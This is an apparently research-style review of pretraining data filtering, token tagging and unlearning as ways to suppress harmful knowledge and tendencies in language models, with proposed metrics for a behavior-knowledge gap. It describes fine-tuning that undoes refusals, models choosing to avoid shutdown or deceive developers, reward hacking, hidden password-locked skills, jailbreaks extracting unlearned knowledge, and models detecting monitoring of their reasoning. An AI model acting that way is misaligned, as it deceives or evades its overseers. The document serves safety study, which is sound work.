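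Restoring a tendency also takes less information than restoring a set of facts. If a drug treats one of 20 equally likely conditions, identifying the right one takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so 1,000 unrelated drugs take about 4,300 bits. Whether to comply with harmful requests is closer to a single choice that applies to all of them, so a few examples may be enough to change it.

Ordinary text teaches a model most of what a tendency requires. A model that follows harmless instructions can also follow harmful ones unless something stops it, and filtering out toxic text doesn't remove the ability to follow instructions.

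### Fine-tuning models to comply with harmful requests

O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, both already trained to follow instructions. One was trained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test the model with the warning token.

They fine-tuned each model on 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, making five passes over the data in 1,218 steps. They then tested the models on 250 other harmful requests. In a separate test without fine-tuning, they put examples of compliance in the prompt.

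After fine-tuning, the filtered models were only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered ones on average. They were substantially more vulnerable to the examples in the prompt. The scores appear only in a plot. They cover only the end of the fine-tuning run, so they don't show how quickly the models began to comply, or whether the filtered models needed many more examples than the unfiltered ones.

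A language model graded the answers on both whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would work, so the score mixes tendency with knowledge. A filtered model that complied readily but gave useless instructions would get a lower score, which could explain its slight advantage.

Circuit breaking was effective in these tests, although a little fine-tuning had undone it in the biology experiments. Which of the two methods works better therefore seems to depend on what the developer wants to suppress. But the two sets of experiments differed in more than their targets. The biology models were four times as large, had no instruction tuning and were fine-tuned for much longer.

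### Toxicity filtering and the ability to recognize toxic text

Earlier work had found that filtering can weaken a tendency without eliminating it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, the web text collection that Li and colleagues later used. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with a public toxicity classifier and removed documents that scored above a threshold.

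They measured how much toxic text each model generated. To measure how well each model recognized toxic text, they fine-tuned it on labeled examples of toxic and harmless text and tested it on new examples. The table shows average changes relative to the model trained on all the text.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
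| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation but removed two-fifths of the text. It worked less well on prompts that were already toxic, where the score fell only from 84.6 to 55.0. This fits the hypothesis, since a model can continue a toxic style that is already in the prompt.

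Recognition fell most on the hardest tests. The score dropped from 84.2 to 75.6 on one set of examples that people had written to fool classifiers, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on a more ordinary set. A smaller training set probably doesn't explain the loss, because a different filter that removed low-quality text kept only 45.6% of the data and improved recognition by 1.8%.

Li and colleagues later found a similar trade-off in their experiments with forum posts, although steering removed the extra toxicity.

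### Removing discussion of AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different tendency by asking whether a language model picks up its behavior from what people write about AI, including science fiction about hostile machines and research on deceptive models.

Their keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the documents in the main training stage and 7.88% in a later, shorter one. They replaced these with repeated documents from the rest of the corpus, so the filtered and unfiltered models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, both trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

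Each test question described a situation in which an AI must choose between an aligned action, meaning one that respected its developers' wishes, and a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. The test had 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts and 1,503 based on a textbook. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, with the two options in both orders.

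On the article questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time and the filtered model 30.9% of the time. On the textbook questions, the rates were 39.6% and 21.7%.

Tice and colleagues also trained models on data that included about 1% synthetic documents describing AI systems behaving either well or badly. All the models then had the same post-training on conversations and preferred answers. The table gives rates of misaligned choices on the article questions. The last two columns show results after post-training, with two different descriptions of the assistant in the prompt.

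| Pretraining data | Before post-training | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.447 | 0.410 | 0.335 |
| Filtered | 0.309 | 0.314 | 0.277 |
| Unfiltered, plus bad behavior | 0.508 | 0.268 | 0.209 |
| Unfiltered, plus good behavior | 0.092 | 0.124 | 0.093 |
| Filtered, plus good behavior | 0.042 | 0.106 | 0.073 |

Filtering changed the tendency here, and some of the change survived post-training. The difference between the first two models shrank from 13.8 percentage points to 9.6 with the shorter description and 5.8 with the longer one. This contradicts a strict version of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis, in which filtering has no lasting effect on tendencies. But they expect filtering to fail when someone tries to train the behavior back in, which this test didn't include.

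Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It lowered the rate by 35.5 points before post-training, even though the model was still trained on all the flagged text. The synthetic documents covered situations from the article questions, which may have helped. But the rate also fell on the textbook questions, from 0.396 to 0.059, and no synthetic documents covered those.

The third row is harder to explain, because the model with extra examples of bad behavior started out worst but ended up better than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behavior easier for post-training to correct. However, when they added such examples only in the later stage of pretraining, the rate after post-training was 0.468 with the shorter description. They trained each model only once, so chance differences between runs may also contribute.

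The filtered model's lower rate doesn't mean it understood the situations better. On a separate personality test, it chose answers associated with traits such as psychopathy more often than the unfiltered model did, and its scores were closer to chance. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had a poor idea of how an AI system should behave.

The kind of filter may also matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, suggests that keyword filters are better suited to specific facts and events, while removing a viewpoint takes a trained classifier. Tice and colleagues got a clear effect with a keyword filter, but it removed most discussion of AI, not just one view of it.

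### What a tagged model would add

Tice and colleagues didn't train a tagged model. Training one would test whether a model can learn facts from discussion of AI without adopting the behavior described. They mention that facts may need separate treatment because detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model detect when it is being monitored. A developer might want to remove those facts even if the model's attitudes were good.

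To add a tagged model, the experimenter would keep the flagged 9.30% of documents, mark them, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. The model would answer the same questions with no tag, with the approved tag and with the flagged tag. It would also answer factual questions whose answers appear only in the flagged documents.

The mixture equation suggests that leaving out the tag would achieve little. Every question in the test before post-training opens by telling the model that it is an artificial intelligence, and most text containing such a phrase would carry the flagged tag. Suppose the phrase is 100 times as common in flagged documents as in others. The odds of the flagged tag then rise from 9.3:90.7 to 930:90.7, a probability of 0.91. If the model chose the misaligned action at the unfiltered rate under the flagged tag and at the filtered rate otherwise, its overall rate would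 be

0.91 × 0.447 + 0.09 × 0.309 = 0.435

This is barely lower than the unfiltered model's 0.447. Supplying the approved tag might help more, but the model's training data would have included very little text about AI with that tag.

Tice and colleagues used a special token as the name of a virtuous character in 28,872 stories, not to mark flagged text. A model asked to act as that character made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model. The synthetic documents about AI systems had a larger effect.

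*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) provides other evidence on tokens and tendencies. It builds on inoculation prompting, which trains a model on harmful examples under a prompt that asks for the harmful behavior, so that the model shows less of it without the prompt. Users can easily reproduce a prompt in plain English, so Africa and Holmes replace it with a new token. They train the token while keeping the model's weights fixed, and remove it when they deploy the model.

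The method worked on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but failed on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and harassment. A token that suppresses one tendency may therefore not suppress another. Africa and Holmes also conclude from their analysis of the model's activations that the method hides the behavior behind inputs users can't access rather than deleting it. Someone with the weights might still be able to access those inputs.

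### Whether a model has to know what it refuses

The main argument for keeping flagged text is that a model needs to recognize bad content to refuse it. The toxicity results give this some support, as does Lee and colleagues' finding that models which gave more correct answers under the token refused more selectively. Rathi and Radford tested the argument on medicine and got a different result.

Researchers fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse consumer health questions while answering ordinary requests. They tested the models on new questions of both kinds, repeating the training three times for each model.

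- **Token removal:** This model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- **Loss masking:** This model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and it also didn't refuse ordinary requests.
- **Document filtering:** This model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

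The document-filtered model would score close to 0 on Lee and colleagues' measure of refusal selectivity. So the evidence against keeping flagged text comes from token filtering, and mainly from removing tokens. A developer who filters whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, can't assume that refusal training will work as well as it does after token filtering.

Rathi and Radford give the same explanation as they did for the topic probes, that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly combines familiar words in hostile ways. That difference would reconcile their result with Longpre and colleagues'. It might also explain why the document-filtered model failed, since it had still seen many medical words.

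A model that can only tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones can't easily refuse one medical subject and answer questions about another. Rathi and Radford's ordinary requests were far from medicine, while Lee and colleagues measured refusals of harmless virology questions, which resemble the flagged ones. Both results may therefore be right, because a model could refuse a whole subject without knowing much about it but might need that knowledge to refuse only some questions within it.

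Refusal also matters less when the flagged content is factual, because a filtered model that fails to refuse a question about a dangerous procedure can only guess at the answer. In real medicine, though, a confident wrong answer is also dangerous. When a model fails to refuse a request for abuse, the text it writes is harmful in itself and requires no rare facts.

### Measurements for facts, skills and attitudes

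Because the held-out test depends on one fact revealing nothing about another, it doesn't carry over to other kinds of flagged content.

| What the flagged text teaches | Most suitable measurement | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as what quendrafil treats | Accuracy on held-out facts after fine-tuning on others | Overlap between the two sets |
| Skills, such as adjusting a dose for body weight | Number of examples needed to match the unfiltered model on new problems | Related practice in unflagged text |
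| Attitudes, such as willingness to recommend reckless doses | Rate of the behavior by default and under each tag | Prompt wording, answer order and later training |

Skills should carry over from one problem to the next, so a filtered model that practices adjusting doses for some patients and then succeeds with others may have learned the skill during the test. The speed of learning is better evidence of what a model knew beforehand. If the tagged model matches the unfiltered one after 50 examples and the filtered model needs 5,000, the tagged model probably had the skill already. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models recovered hidden skills about as quickly as the tagged model in this example. The experimenter should grade solutions by whether they work, since a model can pick up the style of a solution much sooner than the skill needed to produce a correct one.

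Attitudes carry over even more easily, so if a model shows one after being trained to, that is poor evidence that it had the attitude before. O'Brien and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on requests the models hadn't seen, but this couldn't show whether a tendency existed before fine-tuning. A better measure is how often a model shows the behavior before any such training, over many wordings and with the answer options in both orders. For a tagged model, the experimenter can compare the rate under the flagged tag with the default rate. Supplying a tag doesn't change the weights, so any increase reflects something the model had already learned. The experimenter should repeat the measurement after post-training, which changed how Tice and colleagues' models ranked.

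Much flagged content combines an attitude with a fact, and each needs its own score. Suppose people ask for a reckless dose of quendrafil, and a useful answer must give the right number out of 20 possibilities. Fine-tuning on similar requests about other drugs makes both the tagged and the filtered model comply 90% of the time. When they comply, the tagged model gives the right number 70% of the time and the filtered model 5%, the same as guessing. A grader who counts only compliance would find no difference between the models, while one who counts correct answers would score the tagged model at 63% and the filtered model at 4.5%.

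## Calculating the gap between behavior and knowledge

In the earlier quendrafil examples, the tagged model scored 72% with a fact probe and 70% after fine-tuning, while the unfiltered model scored 75% and 82%, so the probe recovered relatively more. Expressing each score as a fraction of the distance between the filtered and unfiltered models' scores makes different tests comparable. The behavior-knowledge gap is the difference between two such fractions, one for elicited knowledge and one for default behavior.

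### The two shares

Let U, T and F be the scores of the unfiltered, tagged and filtered models on the same questions about flagged facts. After all three models have had the same elicitation,

retained share = (T − F) / (U − F)

The shown share is the same ratio calculated from default behavior, with no tag calling for flagged content. Then

behavior-knowledge gap = retained share − shown share

Here is a case with invented scores:

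| | Unfiltered | Tagged | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| After elicitation | 60% | 57% | 30% |
| Default use | 52% | 31% | 28% |

The retained share is 27/30, or 0.90, and the shown share is 3/24, or 0.125, so the gap is 0.775. The tagged model retained nine-tenths of what the unfiltered model learned from the flagged text, but by default it shows only an eighth.

Reports of the gap should also give the share of the knowledge that the tagged model keeps and the share it shows. The gap is zero whether both shares are 0.9 or both are 0.1.

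Subtracting F removes the part of a model's score that it can get without the flagged text, through guessing, shortcuts or related facts in the remaining documents. The recovery rate that Deeb and Roger use for unlearning does not subtract F. With the scores above, that rate would be 57/60, or 0.95, for the tagged model and 0.50 for the filtered model, even though the filtered model never saw the flagged text.

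The three models also need the same treatment. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into parts of a network that the developer can delete. It defines a "kept share", the fraction of the initial drop in WMDP accuracy that survives 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. The formula uses the original model's score from before fine-tuning, so it also counts any change that fine-tuning causes in every model. The paper avoids this problem when it compares models directly after the same fine-tuning. In one test, the RMU model's accuracy rose from 37.4% to 82.0%, while the original model scored 84.5%.

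The two shares have different denominators (30 and 24 points) because even an unfiltered model's answers don't reflect all its knowledge. *Inside-Out* measured this gap in three ordinary open models on about 1,700 questions. For each question, it calculated how often a score from either the model's output probabilities or a probe ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The probe found 40% more knowledge on average, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A tagged model may therefore have a higher probe score than answer score just as ordinary models do, and only a comparison with the unfiltered model can show how much the tag added to the gap.

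### Putting a confidence interval on the gap

The gap combines six scores, so its uncertainty is larger than that of any one of them. Resampling handles this without a special formula:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement, and use the same draw for every model and both conditions. If several questions concern one invented drug, draw whole drugs.
2. For each kind of model, draw training runs with replacement. Keep each run's default and elicited scores together.
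3. Recalculate both shares and the gap.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps.

An approximation shows what to expect. If R is the retained share and the filtered model's errors are unrelated to the others',

SE(R) ≈ √(Var(T) + R² Var(U) + (1 − R)² Var(F) − 2R Cov(T, U)) / (U − F)

Suppose the test has 1,000 independent questions, and the unfiltered and tagged models' elicited answers have a correlation of 0.5. If the other scores are uncorrelated, the standard error is 0.05 for the retained share and 0.08 for the shown share. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.59 to 0.96.

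Suppose that scores also vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the experimenter trained each model three times. If this variation is independent in the two conditions, the interval widens to about 0.53 to 1.02. Even with unlimited questions, it would narrow only to about 0.61 to 0.94. Resampling is also less reliable with three runs, because there are just ten distinct ways to draw them, and it understates the variation between runs by nearly a fifth. The experimenter should therefore report each run's scores as well.

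### Refusals that push scores below chance

Suppose the tagged model in the example refuses 90% of the questions by default and gets 31% of the others right. Its raw score is 3.1%, the shown share becomes −1.04, and the gap is 1.94. That gap is impossible, because it would mean the model fails to show nearly twice as much knowledge as it has.

The error comes from counting a refusal as worse than a guess. For default behavior, a refusal shows no flagged knowledge, so it should count the same as an answer from the filtered model. If c is the share of correct answers, r the share of refusals and f the filtered model's accuracy when it answers, the adjusted score is

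c + r × f

The tagged model's adjusted score is 3.1 + 0.9 × 28, or 28.3%. The shown share is then about 0.01, and the gap is about 0.89. The experimenter should adjust all three models' scores the same way.

A refusal after elicitation means that the elicitation failed, and it doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge. The adjusted score gives a cautious estimate of that knowledge. Accuracy on the answered questions gives a more generous estimate, which assumes the model would do equally well on the questions it refused. If the two estimates are far apart, the experimenter needs a better elicitation method.

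### A small denominator

If the flagged text taught the unfiltered model little, both shares divide by a small number, so small changes in the scores can change them a lot. With scores of 32%, 31% and 28% for the unfiltered, tagged and filtered models, the retained share is 0.75. Moving each score by at most one percentage point can change it to 0.25 (33, 30 and 29) or 1.33 (31, 32 and 28).

Published denominators are small enough to make the retained share imprecise. On the robust subset of WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues report scores of 45.62% for their unfiltered model and 35.83% for a filtered one after extra training on multiple-choice questions, which gives a denominator of 9.8 points. If a tagged model matched the unfiltered one on those 868 questions, its retained share would be 1, give or take about 0.34, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that kept all the knowledge from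 one that kept three-quarters of it.

The best remedy is a test with a larger difference, which the experimenter can create by planting facts and repeating each one more often. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can report differences in percentage points and leave out the ratio. No finite interval for the ratio is trustworthy when the 95% interval for U − F includes zero.

*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) has the same problem with a ratio of the same form, which can fall outside 0 to 100% and become very large when its denominator is close to zero, so it uses ranks instead. It takes the cases where the intact model ranks the right candidate above a wrong one and measures the fraction in which the altered model still does, with 0.5 as chance. For flagged facts, the experimenter could take the questions on which the unfiltered model ranks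 the right condition above a randomly chosen wrong one, and measure how often the tagged and filtered models do the same. This selection favors questions the unfiltered model got right by luck, so the experimenter should use a second unfiltered run to select them.

### Unequal elicitation

The earlier comparison of prompts on 1,000 flagged drugs shows that the retained share depends heavily on the prompt. With the flagged tag, the tagged model gave 800 correct answers, the unfiltered model 480 and the filtered model 30, for a retained share of 1.71. With eight solved examples, the counts were 495, 720 and 45, for a share of 0.67. The weights were the same in both tests. The flagged tag switched off refusals in the tagged model, which was trained to recognize it, but the unfiltered model still refused 40% of the questions. Measuring accuracy only on answered questions removes that advantage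 and gives a share of 1.

Effort can be unequal in less obvious ways. An experimenter who tries ten prompts on the tagged model and only one on the unfiltered model will underestimate U and overestimate the retained share. The experimenter should put the same effort into prompting every model. The best prompt may differ between models, so it should be chosen separately for each, using questions that are not in the final test.

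*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a broader remedy called train-before-test, in which every model practices the task before the test. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar with their multiple-choice training, and the difference between their models only changed from 9.7 to 9.8 points. However, *Test-time RL alignment* warns that practicing on different reasoning datasets can give the same base model substantially different scores, so it is worth checking the result with a second practice set.

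Strong elicitation can also supply answers to the model, even when it only changes the prompt. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to search for a string of tokens that raised its accuracy. When they put this string before each question, the accuracy of the original model, without that training, rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They calculate that a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of the test. Running the same search on the filtered model also adds this kind of gain to F, so subtracting F removes most of it.

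### An average that hides different facts

Even a retained share of exactly 1 doesn't mean the tagged model knows the same facts as the unfiltered one. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a related problem, undoing the effect of test questions that leaked into training data. If half the questions score too high by some amount and the other half too low by the same amount, the average difference is zero even though every question's score is still wrong.

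To test whether tagging changed which facts a model learned, the experimenter can compare the probabilities that the tagged model and an unfiltered model assign to the right answer on each question, then average the absolute differences. Two unfiltered models trained from different starting weights will also disagree on individual facts, so their average difference is the amount to expect by chance. A larger difference between the tagged and unfiltered models would suggest that tagging changed which facts the model learned.

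### Applying the formula to published results

No published experiment supplies all six scores:

| Study | Default: unfiltered | Default: tagged | Default: filtered | Elicited: unfiltered | Elicited: tagged | Elicited: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, biology | Original model | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
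| Korbak and colleagues, toxicity | Yes | With approved tag | Plot only | No | No | No |

Token Inoculation, the method that Lee and colleagues applied to finished models, comes closest because it has a tagged model scored both ways. The missing scores need substitutes. The original model's single score can stand in for the unfiltered model in both conditions, and the 25% expected from guessing can stand in for the filtered model. After the adjustment for refusals, the WMDP-Bio results give these provisional figures:

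| Model | Retained share | Shown share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.02 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.02 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

Without the adjustment, Qwen's shown share would be −0.27 and its gap 1.30. The small positive share after the adjustment comes from the 13.7% of questions that Qwen didn't refuse, 74% of which it got right.

The guessing rate is probably too low a floor, since a filtered model can use shortcuts and general biology. But raising the floor to 40%, close to what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model scored on the full test, would make little difference here. Qwen's retained share would be 1.03 and its shown share would still be 0.12.

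Using a substitute for the unfiltered model is a more serious weakness. Lee and colleagues' models learned most of their biology before the token was introduced, so the retained share measures only whether later training preserved that knowledge. The original model also had no practice giving flagged answers, unlike the model trained with the token. If equal practice raised the original model's score from 79.2% to 82%, Qwen's retained share would fall to 0.97.

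O'Brien and colleagues' experiment has the opposite limitation. It includes the filtered and unfiltered models that set the ends of the scale, but no tagged model to place on it. Training a tagged model on their corpus with the same architecture and token budget would supply the missing results, though the test would need more questions to measure precisely what share of the knowledge that model retains.

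### When prompts, probes and fine-tuning disagree

Each test gives its own retained share. In the earlier invented examples, the tagged model's share is 1.00 with the flagged tag, 0.67 with solved examples, 0.96 with a fact probe and 0.84 after fine-tuning on other facts. A test can easily miss knowledge that a model has, but it is unlikely to detect knowledge that isn't there if the filtered model doesn't show that knowledge under the same procedure. The best estimate is therefore the highest share that passes its controls, not the average, though even the highest share may be too low. Because the highest share may partly reflect luck, the experimenter should choose the test on half of the facts and report its share on the other half.

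In the table below, "high" and "low" describe the tagged model's retained share on each test.

| Prompts | Fact probe | Fine-tuning, held-out facts | Likely reading and next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The model stores the facts and the probe missed them. Try other layers and longer prompts. |
| Low | High | High | The model stores the facts and the prompts were poor. Try the tag in its training position. |
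| Low | High | Low | The model encodes facts it can't easily use, or the probe's data leaked. Repeat with random labels, split by drug. |
| Low | Low | High | The weights hold facts that the test prompts don't activate, or the two sets of facts overlap. Compare the raw scores with the filtered model's. |
| Low | Low | Low | The facts are absent, or the model memorized them in a form that no test reached. Try the original training sentences. |

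Deeb and Roger point out that probes don't reach high accuracy on models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) can still extract the knowledge. *Inside-Out* found extreme cases of the opposite, where probes succeed but answers fail. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

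For the third pattern, *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, describes the gap both as probe accuracy minus answer accuracy and as answer accuracy divided by probe accuracy. It averages answer accuracy over two question formats so that nobody can pick the more convenient one afterward. Because neither calculation subtracts a filtered model's score, the results don't show whether the knowledge came from flagged text.

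A filtered model's results can also conflict between question formats. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to their models' activations that would produce correct answers on 32 practice questions. The same changes were surprisingly effective on other multiple-choice questions, even in filtered models, but not on the cloze version. The researchers suspect that the search had found general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If a filtered model improves in only one format, the improvement is more likely to come from a shortcut than from hidden knowledge.

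### Checking a claim that a tagged model "does not know"

Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of missing information. The weights hold nothing about a fact if a different answer in the training data would have led to the same weights, apart from random variation. A filtered model meets this standard for a planted fact when the filter removes every copy. If the documents had stated that quendrafil treats asthma, the filter would have removed those instead. A tagged model trains on the documents, so its weights almost certainly depend on what they state, and a claim that it doesn't know the fact needs strong evidence. A reader should check that:

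- the experimenter tested more than default behavior, and put the tag where training had put it
- the results list refusals separately from wrong answers
- the unfiltered model clearly beats the filtered one on the same questions
- the experimenter fine-tuned on some flagged facts and tested on others, with a third set for choosing the settings
- the same procedure recovers facts that the model is known to store
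- the result holds for both multiple-choice and open-ended answers

### Checking a claim that a filtered model "cannot learn"

The claim that a model cannot learn the removed text is almost always literally false, since a model that can learn from other text can learn from that text too. It is more defensible to report how much training the model needed to catch up, or a number of tokens after which it was still behind. Glarou and Jaggi report that all their models, including those with added suppression, reached the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers within the amount of fine-tuning they tried.

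It also matters which measure the filtered model caught up on. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters matched the loss on papers after only 0.10 million tokens, but matching that loss doesn't show that a model can answer medical questions. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed alone can't show whether a fact was hidden or removed. The token count therefore needs to be compared with the count for a tagged model trained on the same corpus.

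A model may also relearn slowly because it is less capable overall. Shilov and colleagues controlled for this when they compared filtering with their own method, which confines flagged knowledge to parameters the developer can delete. They chose filtered models from earlier in training whose loss on general knowledge matched that of their finished model, then fine-tuned them all in the same way. Their method was still at least as hard to undo as filtering.

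The fine-tuning procedure can also affect the ranking. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the order in which the models from *Deep Ignorance* recovered could depend on which of these equivalent sets the fine-tuning started from. The finding applies to particular runs and a particular budget, but it means that slow recovery isn't always due to missing information. A careful study tries several optimizers and learning rates and reports the fastest recovery.

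Finally, it helps to check the model's size. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with 113 million parameters needed about 0.006% of its pretraining tokens to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, while the one with 1.03 billion needed about 0.0005%. A percentage measured on a small model therefore probably overstates the protection for a large one.
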